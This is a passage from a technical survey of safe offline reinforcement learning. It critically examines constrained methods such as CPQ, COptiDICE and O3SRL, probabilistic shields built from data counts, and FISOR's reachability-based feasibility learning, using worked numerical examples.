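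$$\lambda_{t+1} = \Lambda\,\frac{\lambda_t e^{\eta z_t}}{\lambda_t e^{\eta z_t} + \Lambda - \lambda_t}.$$

With Λ = 10, λ_t = 5, η = 0.1 and an excess of 5 minutes, the new multiplier is about 6.2. (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would lower the multiplier after a violation and contradicts its stated aim.)

The result is a mixture of all the policies, from which the operator draws one at random at the start of each run. A mixture may be needed because a single policy may not use the budget fully without exceeding it. Suppose a cautious policy has a reward of 50 and a cost of 10, and an aggressive one has a reward of 80 and a cost of 40. The aggressive policy has the higher value of *L* when λ is below 1, and the cautious one when λ is above 1. Neither has a cost equal to the budget of 20, but choosing the aggressive policy for a third of runs gives an average cost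 of 20 and an average reward of 60. In a hospital, this would mean giving a third of patients a treatment that causes 40 minutes of low pressure, which is permissible only because the budget limits the average.

Le and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture's true cost exceeds the budget by no more than a stated margin. Part of the margin comes from the cap and the stopping rule. The rest comes from errors in evaluation and grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient, which takes the worst case over every possible sequence of policies. According to the paper, this coefficient is finite if the behaviour policy takes every action with at least some fixed probability in every state and the environment is random enough to spread runs over all the states. For hospital data to meet this condition, doctors would sometimes have to give every dose in every patient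 state, including doses they avoid as dangerous.

The method worked on data that came close to this condition. In a simulated car race, Le and colleagues used about 1,500 runs from a randomised driving policy and limited both braking and distance from the lane centre. The final mixture met both limits. When Xu and colleagues adapted the method to their robot tasks, where actions are continuous and the data came from just two policies, it diverged on all three.

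### Raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), by Xu and colleagues, makes unfamiliar actions appear unsafe. It first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. CPQ treats an action as unfamiliar if its code is far from the usual range. Training then repeats three updates.

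The first trains the cost critic on the recorded costs while pushing up its estimates for unfamiliar actions:

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a) - c - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}Q_c(s',a')\big)^2\Big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

Here ν produces the unfamiliar actions among those the current policy proposes. CPQ increases the weight α until the unfamiliar actions' estimated cost reaches 1.5 times the budget. A critic trained on doses of up to 4 units can then no longer extrapolate a low cost to 6 units, the way the straight line in the previous section did.

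The second trains the reward critic, giving it credit for future reward only through actions that the cost critic considers affordable:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le b\}\;Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The third step changes the policy to maximise **1**{*Q_c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *b*} *Q_r*(*s*, *a*) over the recorded states, where the indicator **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This step has no multiplier on cost. Xu and colleagues tried one, but the artificially high cost estimates also affected ordinary actions near the edge of the data, and the policy trained poorly.

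A value of zero for an unsafe action is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which the paper assumes. In a task that gives −1 at every step until the agent finishes, a value of zero would make the unsafe action look best, so an operator would have to shift the rewards first.

Xu and colleagues prove that a suitable α raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the budget. However, the theorem covers only actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes, so it applies to rare doses but not to absent ones. A second theorem states that the policy's estimated cost is within the budget in every recorded state. This implies a safe policy only if the critic does not underestimate the true cost, which the theorem does not establish. A familiar action whose cost the critic has learned badly receives no extra penalty.

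### Reweighting the record and bounding its cost

COptiDICE, by Lee and colleagues, avoids estimating a policy's cost by extrapolation. It looks for the best distribution μ(*s*, *a*) of time over states and actions, starting from the distribution μ_D in the data:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] - \kappa\,D_f(\mu\,\|\,\mu_D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[c]\le \bar b.$$

The limit *b̄* applies to the average cost per step, *D_f* measures distance from the data, and κ sets how strongly that distance counts. Another condition requires the time spent in each state to match the rate at which runs enter it, which ensures that some policy can achieve μ.

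The unknown is the ratio *w* = μ/μ_D, which says how much more often the new policy should take a recorded action in its state. If *D_f* is the average of (*w* − 1)²/2, the solution is

$$w(s,a) = \max\Big(0,\ 1 + \frac{e(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big), \qquad e(s,a) = r - \lambda c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - v(s),$$

where *v* is a learned value for each state. The quantity *e* measures how much better an action is than the state's value, after the penalty on cost. With κ = 2, an action with *e* = 2 gets double weight and one with *e* = −2 drops out. The final policy imitates the recorded actions in proportion to *w*. An action that never appears has no entry to reweight.

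The average of *wc* over the data estimates the new policy's cost, but in the experiments a version that constrained this estimate directly often broke the limit. COptiDICE therefore computes a higher figure, *U*. It considers every reweighting of the data within a KL divergence ρ of the original, requires the result to remain consistent with how states follow one another, and takes the one with the highest cost. The multiplier then follows the rule

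$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(U - \bar b)\big).$$

Suppose a one-step task has *w* = 1 throughout, and 3% of 500 entries have a cost of 1 while the rest have none. With ρ = 0.0077, the worst reweighting raises the estimated cost from 0.03 to about 0.053. This ρ is 3.84 divided by the number of entries. According to Lee and colleagues, that choice gives a valid 95% upper limit in a related method, CoinDICE, as the dataset grows.

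This confidence level does not apply to COptiDICE, because the method treats *w* as known even though it derives *w* from the same data it uses to bound the cost. The developer tunes the parameter ρ, and the evidence that the final policy meets its limit is experimental. On a simulated walking robot, Lee and colleagues varied the share of recorded runs that met the constraint from 80% down to 20%. When most of the runs violated the constraint, the version without the upper bound violated the limit severely, while the full method was more robust.

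### Learning the multiplier online: O3SRL

Each round of Le and colleagues' game needs two runs of offline learning and four off-policy evaluations. O3SRL, by Chemingui and colleagues, plays the same game with one run of offline learning per round. It gives the offline learner the reward

$$r' = r - \lambda_t\,\big(c - (1-\gamma)b\big),$$

in which (1 − γ)*b* is the budget's share for one step. For a discounted budget of 20 and γ = 0.99, the share is 0.2. An online optimisation algorithm then chooses the next multiplier. "Online" refers to the multiplier, which changes from round to round. The agent still has no contact with its environment.

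The main theorem concerns distributions *D* over policies, with *L*(*D*, λ) defined as before but averaged over *D*. It makes two assumptions about every round *t* = 1, …, *T*:

- The offline learner returns a distribution *D_t* whose expected total of *r′* is, on average over datasets of size *n*, within ε_off(*n*) of the best possible.
- The multipliers λ_t, all between 0 and Λ, have a regret of at most *R_T*, where *R_T*/*T* tends to zero. Regret is the amount by which their total loss exceeds that of the best single multiplier in hindsight:

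$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(D_t,\lambda_t) - \min_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(D_t,\lambda) \le R_T.$$

Let *D̄* and λ̄ be the averages over all rounds. Then for every distribution *D* and every λ between 0 and Λ,

$$L(D,\bar\lambda) - \varepsilon \ \le\ L(\bar D,\bar\lambda)\ \le\ L(\bar D,\lambda) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{off}}(n) + \frac{R_T}{T}.$$

In words, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. The theorem does not mention the budget, but a limit on cost follows from it. If λ\* is the multiplier at the exact solution and Λ is larger than λ\*, then

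$$J_c(\bar D) - b \ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Lambda - \lambda^*}.$$

In the example with the cautious and aggressive policies, λ\* is 1. With Λ = 5 and ε = 2, the mixture exceeds the budget by at most 1 minute. With Λ = 0.5, the aggressive policy is the best response to every permitted multiplier, so the game settles at a cost of 40, twice the budget, even with no error.

Chemingui and colleagues argue that any positive cap leaves the problem unchanged, but this example contradicts that. The cap also mattered in their own experiment on a simulated drone that flies in circles, where the trained policy's cost was 13.32 times the budget with a cap of 2 and 0.23 times with a cap of 5.

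### What the assumptions demand

Coverage enters the theorem through the error ε_off(*n*), which Chemingui and colleagues note typically shrinks as 1/√*n* when coverage is good. The record must cover a near-optimal policy for each multiplier that the algorithm tries. At λ = 0 that is the policy with the highest reward regardless of cost, which in the example is the aggressive one. If a hospital's doctors never treated patients aggressively, its records may therefore fail the assumption, even though nobody intends to release that policy. Ko and colleagues describe this problem with intermediate policies.

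The paper responds that common measures of coverage hardly depend on the reward. This is true of a coefficient that takes the worst case over all policies, but a coefficient for the optimal policy alone can change greatly with λ because the optimal policy changes.

The assumption about regret hides another demand. To choose multipliers well, the algorithm needs to know how much each *D_t* really costs, which requires off-policy evaluation. The practical version of O3SRL avoids a separate evaluation by choosing from a fixed list of *K* multipliers with EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices in which one sees the result only of the option chosen. After using multiplier λ_t, it updates the probability *P*(λ_t) of choosing it again by

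$$P(\lambda_t) \ \propto\ P(\lambda_t)\,\exp\!\Big(-\eta\,\frac{\tilde V_t}{P(\lambda_t)}\Big),$$

where *Ṽ_t* is the learner's estimate of the total *r′* that its policy will collect. A policy that exceeds the budget has a lower total under a larger multiplier, so the probabilities shift towards larger multipliers. Dividing by *P*(λ_t) compensates for multipliers that the algorithm rarely tries.

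A second theorem, which covers this version, assumes that *Ṽ_t* is correct on average. Offline, that estimate must come from the recorded data, so it is subject to the same extrapolation errors as any critic. O3SRL saves computation and removes several places where errors could accumulate, but the multiplier still depends on an estimate that nobody has checked against real outcomes.

The guarantee is also weaker in form than a Seldonian test's. The learner's error is averaged over datasets, with no confidence parameter δ, so the theorem does not limit how often an unlucky dataset leads to a large violation. Converting the result into a limit on cost also requires a finite λ\*. The standard argument ensures this by assuming that some policy costs strictly less than the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

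### From the theorem to the neural network

The version of O3SRL that Chemingui and colleagues tested makes two further changes. The learner takes only ten gradient steps per round instead of training to near-optimality. The algorithm also returns the last policy instead of the mixture, because storing every network would take too much memory. In the two-policy example, the mixture has a cost of 20 minutes, but the last policy could be either the cautious one or the aggressive one, and the theorem does not bound its cost.

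The second theorem is also too loose for the settings in the experiments. Its proof includes an error of *H*/*K* from using a list of *K* multipliers, where *H* = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and the five multipliers in the main experiments, this term is 20. If each step's reward is at most 1, the highest possible total is 100, so this term alone is a fifth of the maximum.

The tested version nevertheless kept its average cost within a tight budget on all eight tasks in the main comparison. This result depended on settings that the theory does not determine. When the number of gradient steps per round was raised from ten to 100, the drone's average cost rose from 0.23 to 4.87 times the budget. In another test, five fixed multipliers, from smallest to largest, gave costs of 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0 times the budget. Chemingui and colleagues object that choosing a fixed multiplier would require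 trying policies in the environment. The same objection applies to the cap and the number of steps, because the evidence for their values comes from running trained policies in a simulator.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network to minimise cost, then adjusts the same network to raise reward. In the first phase, the network imitates recorded actions, weighting each by exp(−β*A_c*), where *A_c* is how much more the action costs than is usual in its state and β sets how selective the imitation is. In the second phase, the weights are exp(β*A_r* − λ*A_c*), where *A_r* is the same measure for reward.

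For the policy π_safe from the first phase, Yang and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{safe}}) \le b + O\!\left(\frac{c_{\max}\sqrt{C_{\text{safe}}}\,\sqrt{dL\log d + \log(1/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where *c*_max is the largest cost of a step, *C*_safe is a coverage coefficient, and *d* and *L* are the network's numbers of parameters and layers. A coefficient of 100 makes the margin ten times as large as perfect coverage would.

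This bound does not apply to the second phase, and the operator receives the policy after that phase. Yang and colleagues assume that the network retains what it learned about safety, and they add the penalty λ to help it do so. But they suggest estimating the cost that controls λ from a random batch of the recorded data. A plain average over such a batch measures the behaviour policy's cost. If that average is below the budget, λ falls to zero whatever the new policy does.

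The bound is also far too loose for ordinary networks. With γ = 0.99, a million recorded steps, costs of at most 1 and perfect coverage, the margin for a small network of three layers and 100,000 parameters is about 18,600, assuming the constant hidden in the *O* notation is 1. The total discounted cost can never exceed 100. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 350 trillion steps. An operator can still use the formula to see which changes help (better coverage, a shorter horizon or more data), but not to determine whether a particular network meets its budget.

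Recent variants mostly change how the algorithm represents the data. Yang and colleagues describe methods that use diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise, to keep a policy close to complicated recorded behaviour. Other variants first learn a compressed (latent) representation of the safety constraint, then maximise reward within it. A better model of the data can make unfamiliar actions easier to detect, but it adds no information about their cost.

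## Shields that remove unsafe actions on the evidence of the data

The methods in the previous section influence a policy only during training. A shield restrains it at every step afterwards. The original kind of shield requires a model of the environment, which more recent work builds from recorded data.

### Shielding with a known model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when a valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. An agent learns to save energy by choosing when to open the valve, and the shield keeps it within these rules.

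The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

To find such limits, the method treats the task as a game between the agent and the environment. It first marks every state that breaks a rule as lost. It then also marks as lost any state where every available action could lead to a lost state if the environment behaved as badly as the model permits, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a lost state. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

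Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rules, and that the shield blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the model. The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works with a finished policy, so an operator could add such a shield to a network trained offline.

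The model can be coarse. The tank's shield uses only the ranges of the flows, not their probabilities. But if a burst pipe let in 5 litres per second, which is outside those ranges, the guarantee would no longer apply.

Because the model contains no probabilities, the shield cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million accident from a likely one. Almost any dose of a drug has some chance of causing a collapse, so this kind of shield could block every dose. A shield that allows small risks needs probabilities, which in the offline setting have to come from the recorded data.

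### Keeping the baseline's choice where records are few

An older offline method already uses the number of records to decide where a policy may change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, introduced the method, known as SPIBB. It starts from a baseline policy π_b, which also collected the data. If *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the record contains action *a* in state *s*, the new policy must satisfy

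$$\pi(a\mid s) = \pi_b(a\mid s) \quad\text{whenever } N(s,a) \le N_{\min}.$$

SPIBB gives the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value. Suppose doctors gave patients in a certain condition a low dose 10 times, a medium dose 6 times and a high dose 4 times, and *N*_min is 5. The high dose keeps its probability of 0.2. If the medium dose has a higher estimated value than the low one, it gets the other 0.8.

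As in other safe policy improvement, the guarantee concerns reward. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_b) - \zeta,$$

where the tolerance ζ depends on *N*_min and δ. A higher *N*_min makes the guarantee tighter but leaves fewer actions that the policy can change. Experiments often use very low values, such as 3 or 7. Three records can only give an estimated probability of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so the formal tolerance at such a value is very wide.

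The guarantee does not limit harm, so SPIBB relies on a baseline that is already safe. If all four patients who received the high dose had collapsed, SPIBB would still give it to one patient in five, because the rule does not use the outcomes of rarely recorded actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that can drop a rarely recorded action if it looks bad, but labels only the strict rule as proven.

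Like importance sampling, SPIBB needs the probabilities of the policy that collected the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds for a baseline estimated from the data, provided there are finitely many states and actions. The estimate is how often each action appears in each state. For a state that never appears, a common choice is to give every action the same probability. The agent then falls back on a random dose in an unfamiliar situation, although no doctor would choose a dose at random.

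### Building a shield from counts

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Galesloot and colleagues, adds the missing limit on harm. The operator supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a graph of which states can follow each action. The transition probabilities come from the data. In the hospital example, the unsafe state might be a collapse, and the target state might be a patient who is stable without the pump.

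The method first puts an interval around each probability using Hoeffding's inequality. With *N* records of an action in a state, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition. As with the bounds in the diabetes experiment, it equals the total permitted chance of error divided by the number of transitions. The experiments use a total of 0.1. In a model with 100 possible transitions, δ_T is then 0.001.

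Suppose 1% of the recorded uses of an action led to a collapse. With 200 records, η is about 0.138, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 14.8%. With 2,400 records, the bound is about 5%.

The second step finds the worst case over a whole run. Let *G*(*s*, *a*) be the guaranteed chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, if the agent takes action *a* now and the safest actions afterwards. It satisfies

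$$G(s,a) = \min_{P}\ \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,G(s'), \qquad G(s) = \max_{a} G(s,a),$$

with *G* = 1 in target states and *G* = 0 in unsafe ones. The minimum is over all the transition probabilities that fit the intervals. The shield allows an action if *G*(*s*, *a*) is greater than 1 − θ, where θ is the largest acceptable risk of failure.

The pessimism compounds with each step. In the following table, the patient needs one, two or ten treatment decisions, and 1% of the recorded uses of each treatment led to failure.

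| Records of each treatment | Worst case, 1 decision | 2 decisions | 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.8% | 27.4% | 79.8% |
| 2,400 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.0% |
| True rate of 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |

With θ = 0.2, 200 records are enough for one decision but not two, and 2,400 are enough for two but not ten. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity. With 2 failures in 200 records, Hoeffding's bound is 14.8%, while the exact binomial bound at the same confidence is about 5.9%.

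Large models add little to the width of the intervals, because the width depends on δ_T only through a logarithm. The largest benchmark in the paper has 117,649 states and four actions, so it has at least 470,596 transitions. This number of transitions raises η for 200 records from 0.138 to about 0.200. Collecting 200 records of every action in every state is harder, since it would take at least 94 million recorded steps.

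### What the shield assumes

The graph of possible transitions cannot safely come from the same data. If none of the 200 recorded uses of a dose led to a collapse, an analyst who built the graph from the record would leave out the transition to collapse. The method would then fix the probability of that transition at zero, and no interval would allow for it. A hospital would need medical knowledge to say which outcomes are possible for each dose in each condition.

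The threshold must also be feasible, meaning that every state offers at least one action with risk below θ. If a state has no such action, the implementation allows the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good. This fallback is sensible, but the guarantee does not cover it. Such states may be common when data are sparse, because wide intervals make every risky action look bad.

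Like the earlier tests, the shield assumes that conditions have not changed and that no hidden confounding distorts the counts. It works with a finite list of states, so an operator would have to divide blood pressure into bands. Filters based on barrier functions, covered in the next section, can handle continuous values.

The implementation weakens the guarantee slightly. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but the implementation centres each interval on an estimate that combines the counts with a prior. The prior pulls the estimate towards equal probabilities for all outcomes, which is cautious when failure is rare but makes an action that usually fails look safer than its record suggests. The stated confidence is therefore not exact when there are few records.

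### Shielded SPIBB and its results

The shield could be used with other learning methods, but the paper applies it mainly to SPIBB. The shield first removes the forbidden actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. In the example with three doses, forbidding the high dose changes the baseline probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline using only permitted actions. The guarantee of improvement is relative to the shielded baseline, which may earn less reward than the original, so the new policy could also earn less than the doctors did.

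Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | States | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal and avoid five traps in a randomly generated problem | 50 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | Keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over | 26 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | Cross a slippery 8 × 8 grid without falling into a hole | 64 | 0.2 |
| Pacman | Cross a 7 × 7 maze and avoid two randomly moving ghosts | 117,649 | 0.01 |

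They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward over all runs and over the worst 1%. They also shielded DUIPI, an algorithm that lowers an action's estimated value when the estimate is uncertain.

With small datasets, the shielded versions generally did better than the unshielded ones on both measures, and the gain was usually larger in the worst 1%. With large datasets, the two performed similarly. The largest difference was in Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, shielded policies almost never had a negative average reward, but with little data they avoided the holes without reaching the goal.

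The shield's prior knowledge probably explains part of the gain on small datasets. In Frozen Lake, an action that could make the agent slip into a hole needs about 120 records before the upper bound on its risk can fall below 20%, even if none of those records ended in a hole. With fewer records, the shield mostly avoids such actions because the graph shows where they could lead. The unshielded algorithms estimate all transitions from the data, without the graph.

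The experiments also measured safety only indirectly. In all four tasks, entering an unsafe state gives a negative reward and everything else gives zero or more. A negative average therefore proves that a policy is sometimes unsafe, but a policy with a positive average may be unsafe too. If a goal were worth +1 and a hole −1, a policy that reached the goal in 60% of runs and fell into a hole in the other 40% would have a positive average (ignoring discounting). The paper does not report how often the policies entered unsafe states.

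The worst-1% results are better than the theory guarantees. With a total permitted error of 0.1, the intervals may fail to contain the true probabilities for up to 10% of datasets, so the guarantee could fail in all ten of the worst runs. The good results in those runs are experimental evidence that the intervals are conservative.

More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse. As the intervals narrowed, more risky actions passed the fixed threshold θ, and the baseline began to take them. An operator who chooses θ for a small dataset may therefore need to lower it as records accumulate.

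### How risk accumulates

Even a shield computed from the exact probabilities can allow a policy that is almost certain to fail. Suppose that in one state, action A fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state, while action B always reaches the target. If A doesn't fail, the agent can then choose B, so choosing A once leaves a 0.9 chance of success. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows A every time, so it also allows a policy that always chooses A and almost certainly fails.

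If the agent survives, it returns to the same state and the shield allows A again. The probability of failure is 0.19 if the agent chooses A twice, 0.27 if it does so three times and 0.65 if it does so ten times. A policy that always chooses A is certain to fail eventually, yet it meets the paper's definition of a safe policy, which requires only that every action passes the threshold.

An agent could easily learn to do this. If each use of A gives a reward of 1, B gives none and a failure carries a penalty of less than 10, then A has a positive expected reward every time, so the policy with the highest reward never chooses B.

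Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk, which keeps the calculation tractable. The shield guarantees that after each permitted action the agent still has a route to the target with a risk of at most θ, but the agent need not take it.

A limit on the total does follow from the guarantee, because no permitted action can have more than a θ chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. If the threshold is feasible throughout and the intervals are correct, the probability of a failure within *H* steps is at most

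$$1 - (1-\theta)^H.$$

The shortest route across the Pacman maze has at least 12 moves. With θ = 0.01, the bound for 12 moves is about 11%. With θ = 0.2, the bound for ten moves is 89%.

To keep the risk below 10% over 100 steps using this bound, an operator would need a threshold θ of about 0.00105. For an action that can lead directly to an unsafe state, Hoeffding's inequality with δ_T = 0.001 would require about 3.4 million records with no failures. The exact binomial bound would require about 7,200. Both figures leave out later risk, which counts towards the same threshold.

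### Shields that limit the total risk

A shield that remembered past risk could allow A twice and then require B, keeping the total at 0.19. But memory alone does not solve the problem in general. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit between 0 and 1 while leaving every safe policy unchanged.

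The proof uses a small example. Half of all runs go to state X and half to state Y. Each state has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the total probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one state, whether X or Y, meets the limit. A shield that leaves both of these policies unchanged must allow the fatal action in both states, so it also allows a policy that chooses it in both and always fails.

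A shield has access to only one run, so when the agent reaches X, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in Y. This is a problem unless the limit is zero, in which case the fatal action is forbidden everywhere. The classical shield can therefore be completely safe without changing any safe policy.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible in the runs that did not happen. It adds up the extra risk along the current run, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. In the example with A and B, the total is 0.1 after one use of A, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three, so a limit of 0.2 blocks the third use. But in the example with X and Y, it allows both fatal actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other runs and blocks both actions. It always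 keeps to the limit, but it was overly conservative in the experiments.

Another compromise is to divide the permitted risk in advance. One shield allows the fatal action with a probability of up to 0.3 in X and 0.7 in Y, which gives a total of 0.5. No shield could allow more policies without breaking the limit. Many other divisions are equally valid, so someone has to choose one.

The researchers make this choice using a log of the actions an agent wants to take. Their method starts with a classical shield and adds logged actions one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit, so actions that appear early in the log have priority. The log can grow during use, but the shield must then change only between runs, because changing it at every step can let unsafe policies through.

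In a simulated drone delivery task, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. The researchers compared three shields at two limits:

| Shield | Limit 5%: crash risk | Actions allowed | Limit 20%: crash risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Judges each action by its added risk | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | All |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

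The shield that judged actions separately was nearly as restrictive as the classical shield at the lower risk limit, but at the higher limit it allowed every action and exceeded the limit. The shield built from a log kept the risk almost exactly at the permitted level. In most of the tasks, it came close to its maximum share of allowed actions after about 40,000 construction steps.

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) make the agent itself divide the risk. Their method adds the remaining permitted risk, *q*, to the state. With each action, the agent must also specify how much risk to keep for each possible next state, with an unsafe state counting as 1. The average of these amounts, weighted by probability, cannot exceed *q*.

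In the example with A and B, if the starting limit is 0.2, the first use of A must leave an allowance *q*′ such that 0.1 + 0.9*q*′ ≤ 0.2, so *q*′ is at most 0.111. A second use leaves at most 0.012. A third would need an allowance of at least 0.1, so the agent may choose A only with a probability of about 12% and must otherwise choose B. The total risk is then exactly 0.2. In the example with X and Y, the agent has to declare its allowance for both states before it reaches either, which gives the shield the information that the impossibility proof assumes it lacks.

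Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy learned in this extended problem keeps the total probability of failure within the limit, and that the best such policy is close to the best safe policy overall. Their method needs the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and Heck and colleagues' method needs the whole model, so neither can use recorded data directly.

An operator could try to combine the shields of Heck and colleagues with intervals built from counts by treating the worst case as the true model. If the intervals were correct, the limit on total risk would also hold in the real environment. Heck and colleagues suggest that their shields could work with methods that learn a model if the model's accuracy has a formal guarantee.

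Such a combination would need a lot of data. Suppose A failed in 10% of its recorded uses, the limit on total risk is 0.2 and δ_T is 0.001. With 200 records, the upper bound on A's failure rate is 23.8%, so the shield would never let the agent choose A with certainty. With 2,400 records, the bound is 14.0%, and the agent could use A once. The agent would need about 122,000 records to use A twice, even though two uses are safe if the true rate is 10%.

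## Learning which states can still be kept safe

A shield built from counts needs a finite list of states and many records of each action in each state. Speed, position and blood pressure vary continuously, so few exact states appear more than once in the recorded data. The methods in this section instead train a network to estimate, for any state, whether some policy could still avoid every future violation. The states where this is possible form the safe region, also called the feasible set.

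### Violations that are already unavoidable

A car travelling at 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², needs 10 m to stop. At 8 m from a wall it has not yet broken any rule, so the recorded cost is still zero, but it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking. At speed *v* and distance *d*, the car is in the safe region only if *d* is at least *v*²/10.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, describes this region with a single function. Let *h*(*s*) be positive exactly where a state breaks the rule, as in the first section. The reachability value is the worst violation that will occur if the agent follows the best possible policy from now on:

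$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

For the car, let *h* be the number of metres it has gone past the wall's position, as if it could drive through. At 12 m from the wall, *h* is −12 and the value is −2, because the car can stop 2 m short. At 8 m, *h* is −8 but the value is +2. The safe region is all states with a value of zero or less.

The value of a state is either its own *h* or the value of the best next state, whichever is larger. This rule alone does not determine the answer, because a large enough constant also satisfies it and would mark every state as lost. Learning algorithms therefore add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

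$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big(h(s),\,V_h(s')\big), \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a').$$

Discounting makes distant violations look less serious. Suppose *h* is −1 in every safe state and 25 in every unsafe one. A state from which a violation is certain in exactly *k* steps then has a value of 26γ^*k* − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative once *k* exceeds 324, so the state looks safe even though a violation is certain. If *h* were 1 instead of 25 in unsafe states, this would happen once *k* exceeded 68.

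### FISOR: learning the region from recorded actions

The minimum over actions is a problem offline, because the critic may underestimate the danger of an action that nobody has tried. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, avoid it in a method called FISOR, which uses the labels −1 and 25. FISOR replaces the minimum with an asymmetric average, called an expectile, over the recorded actions:

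$$\min_{V_h}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q_h(s,a) > V_h(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when *V_h* is above a recorded action's value as when it is below. This pulls *V_h* towards the values of the safest recorded actions without evaluating any unrecorded ones. As τ approaches 1, *V_h* approaches the value of the safest recorded action.

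At τ = 0.9 the average is still cautious. Suppose some of the recorded actions in a state lead straight to a violation (value 25) and the rest are completely safe (value −1). If more than about 26% of the actions are dangerous, the average is positive and FISOR marks the state as lost. The learned region therefore depends partly on how often the behaviour policy made mistakes. At τ = 0.99 this threshold would be about 80%, but the estimate would rest on fewer records.

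FISOR next trains a reward critic with a mirrored version of the same average, then a diffusion model that imitates recorded actions, giving them different weights. Inside the safe region, high-reward actions that stay inside get more weight. Outside it, reward has no effect, and actions with the smallest predicted violation get more weight. A car 8 m from the wall, for example, would brake fully to reduce the impact. The policy needs no multiplier between reward and cost, which removes one difficulty of the Lagrangian methods.

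*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* compares FISOR with other methods on 26 simulated tasks from DSRL, a public benchmark for offline safe learning. FISOR kept its average cost within the limit on all 26, while CPQ and COptiDICE often exceeded it. But FISOR is designed to avoid violations entirely, and its average cost was zero (to two decimal places) on only seven tasks. On one of the others, a simulated hopping robot broke its speed limit on an average of 5.5 steps per run.

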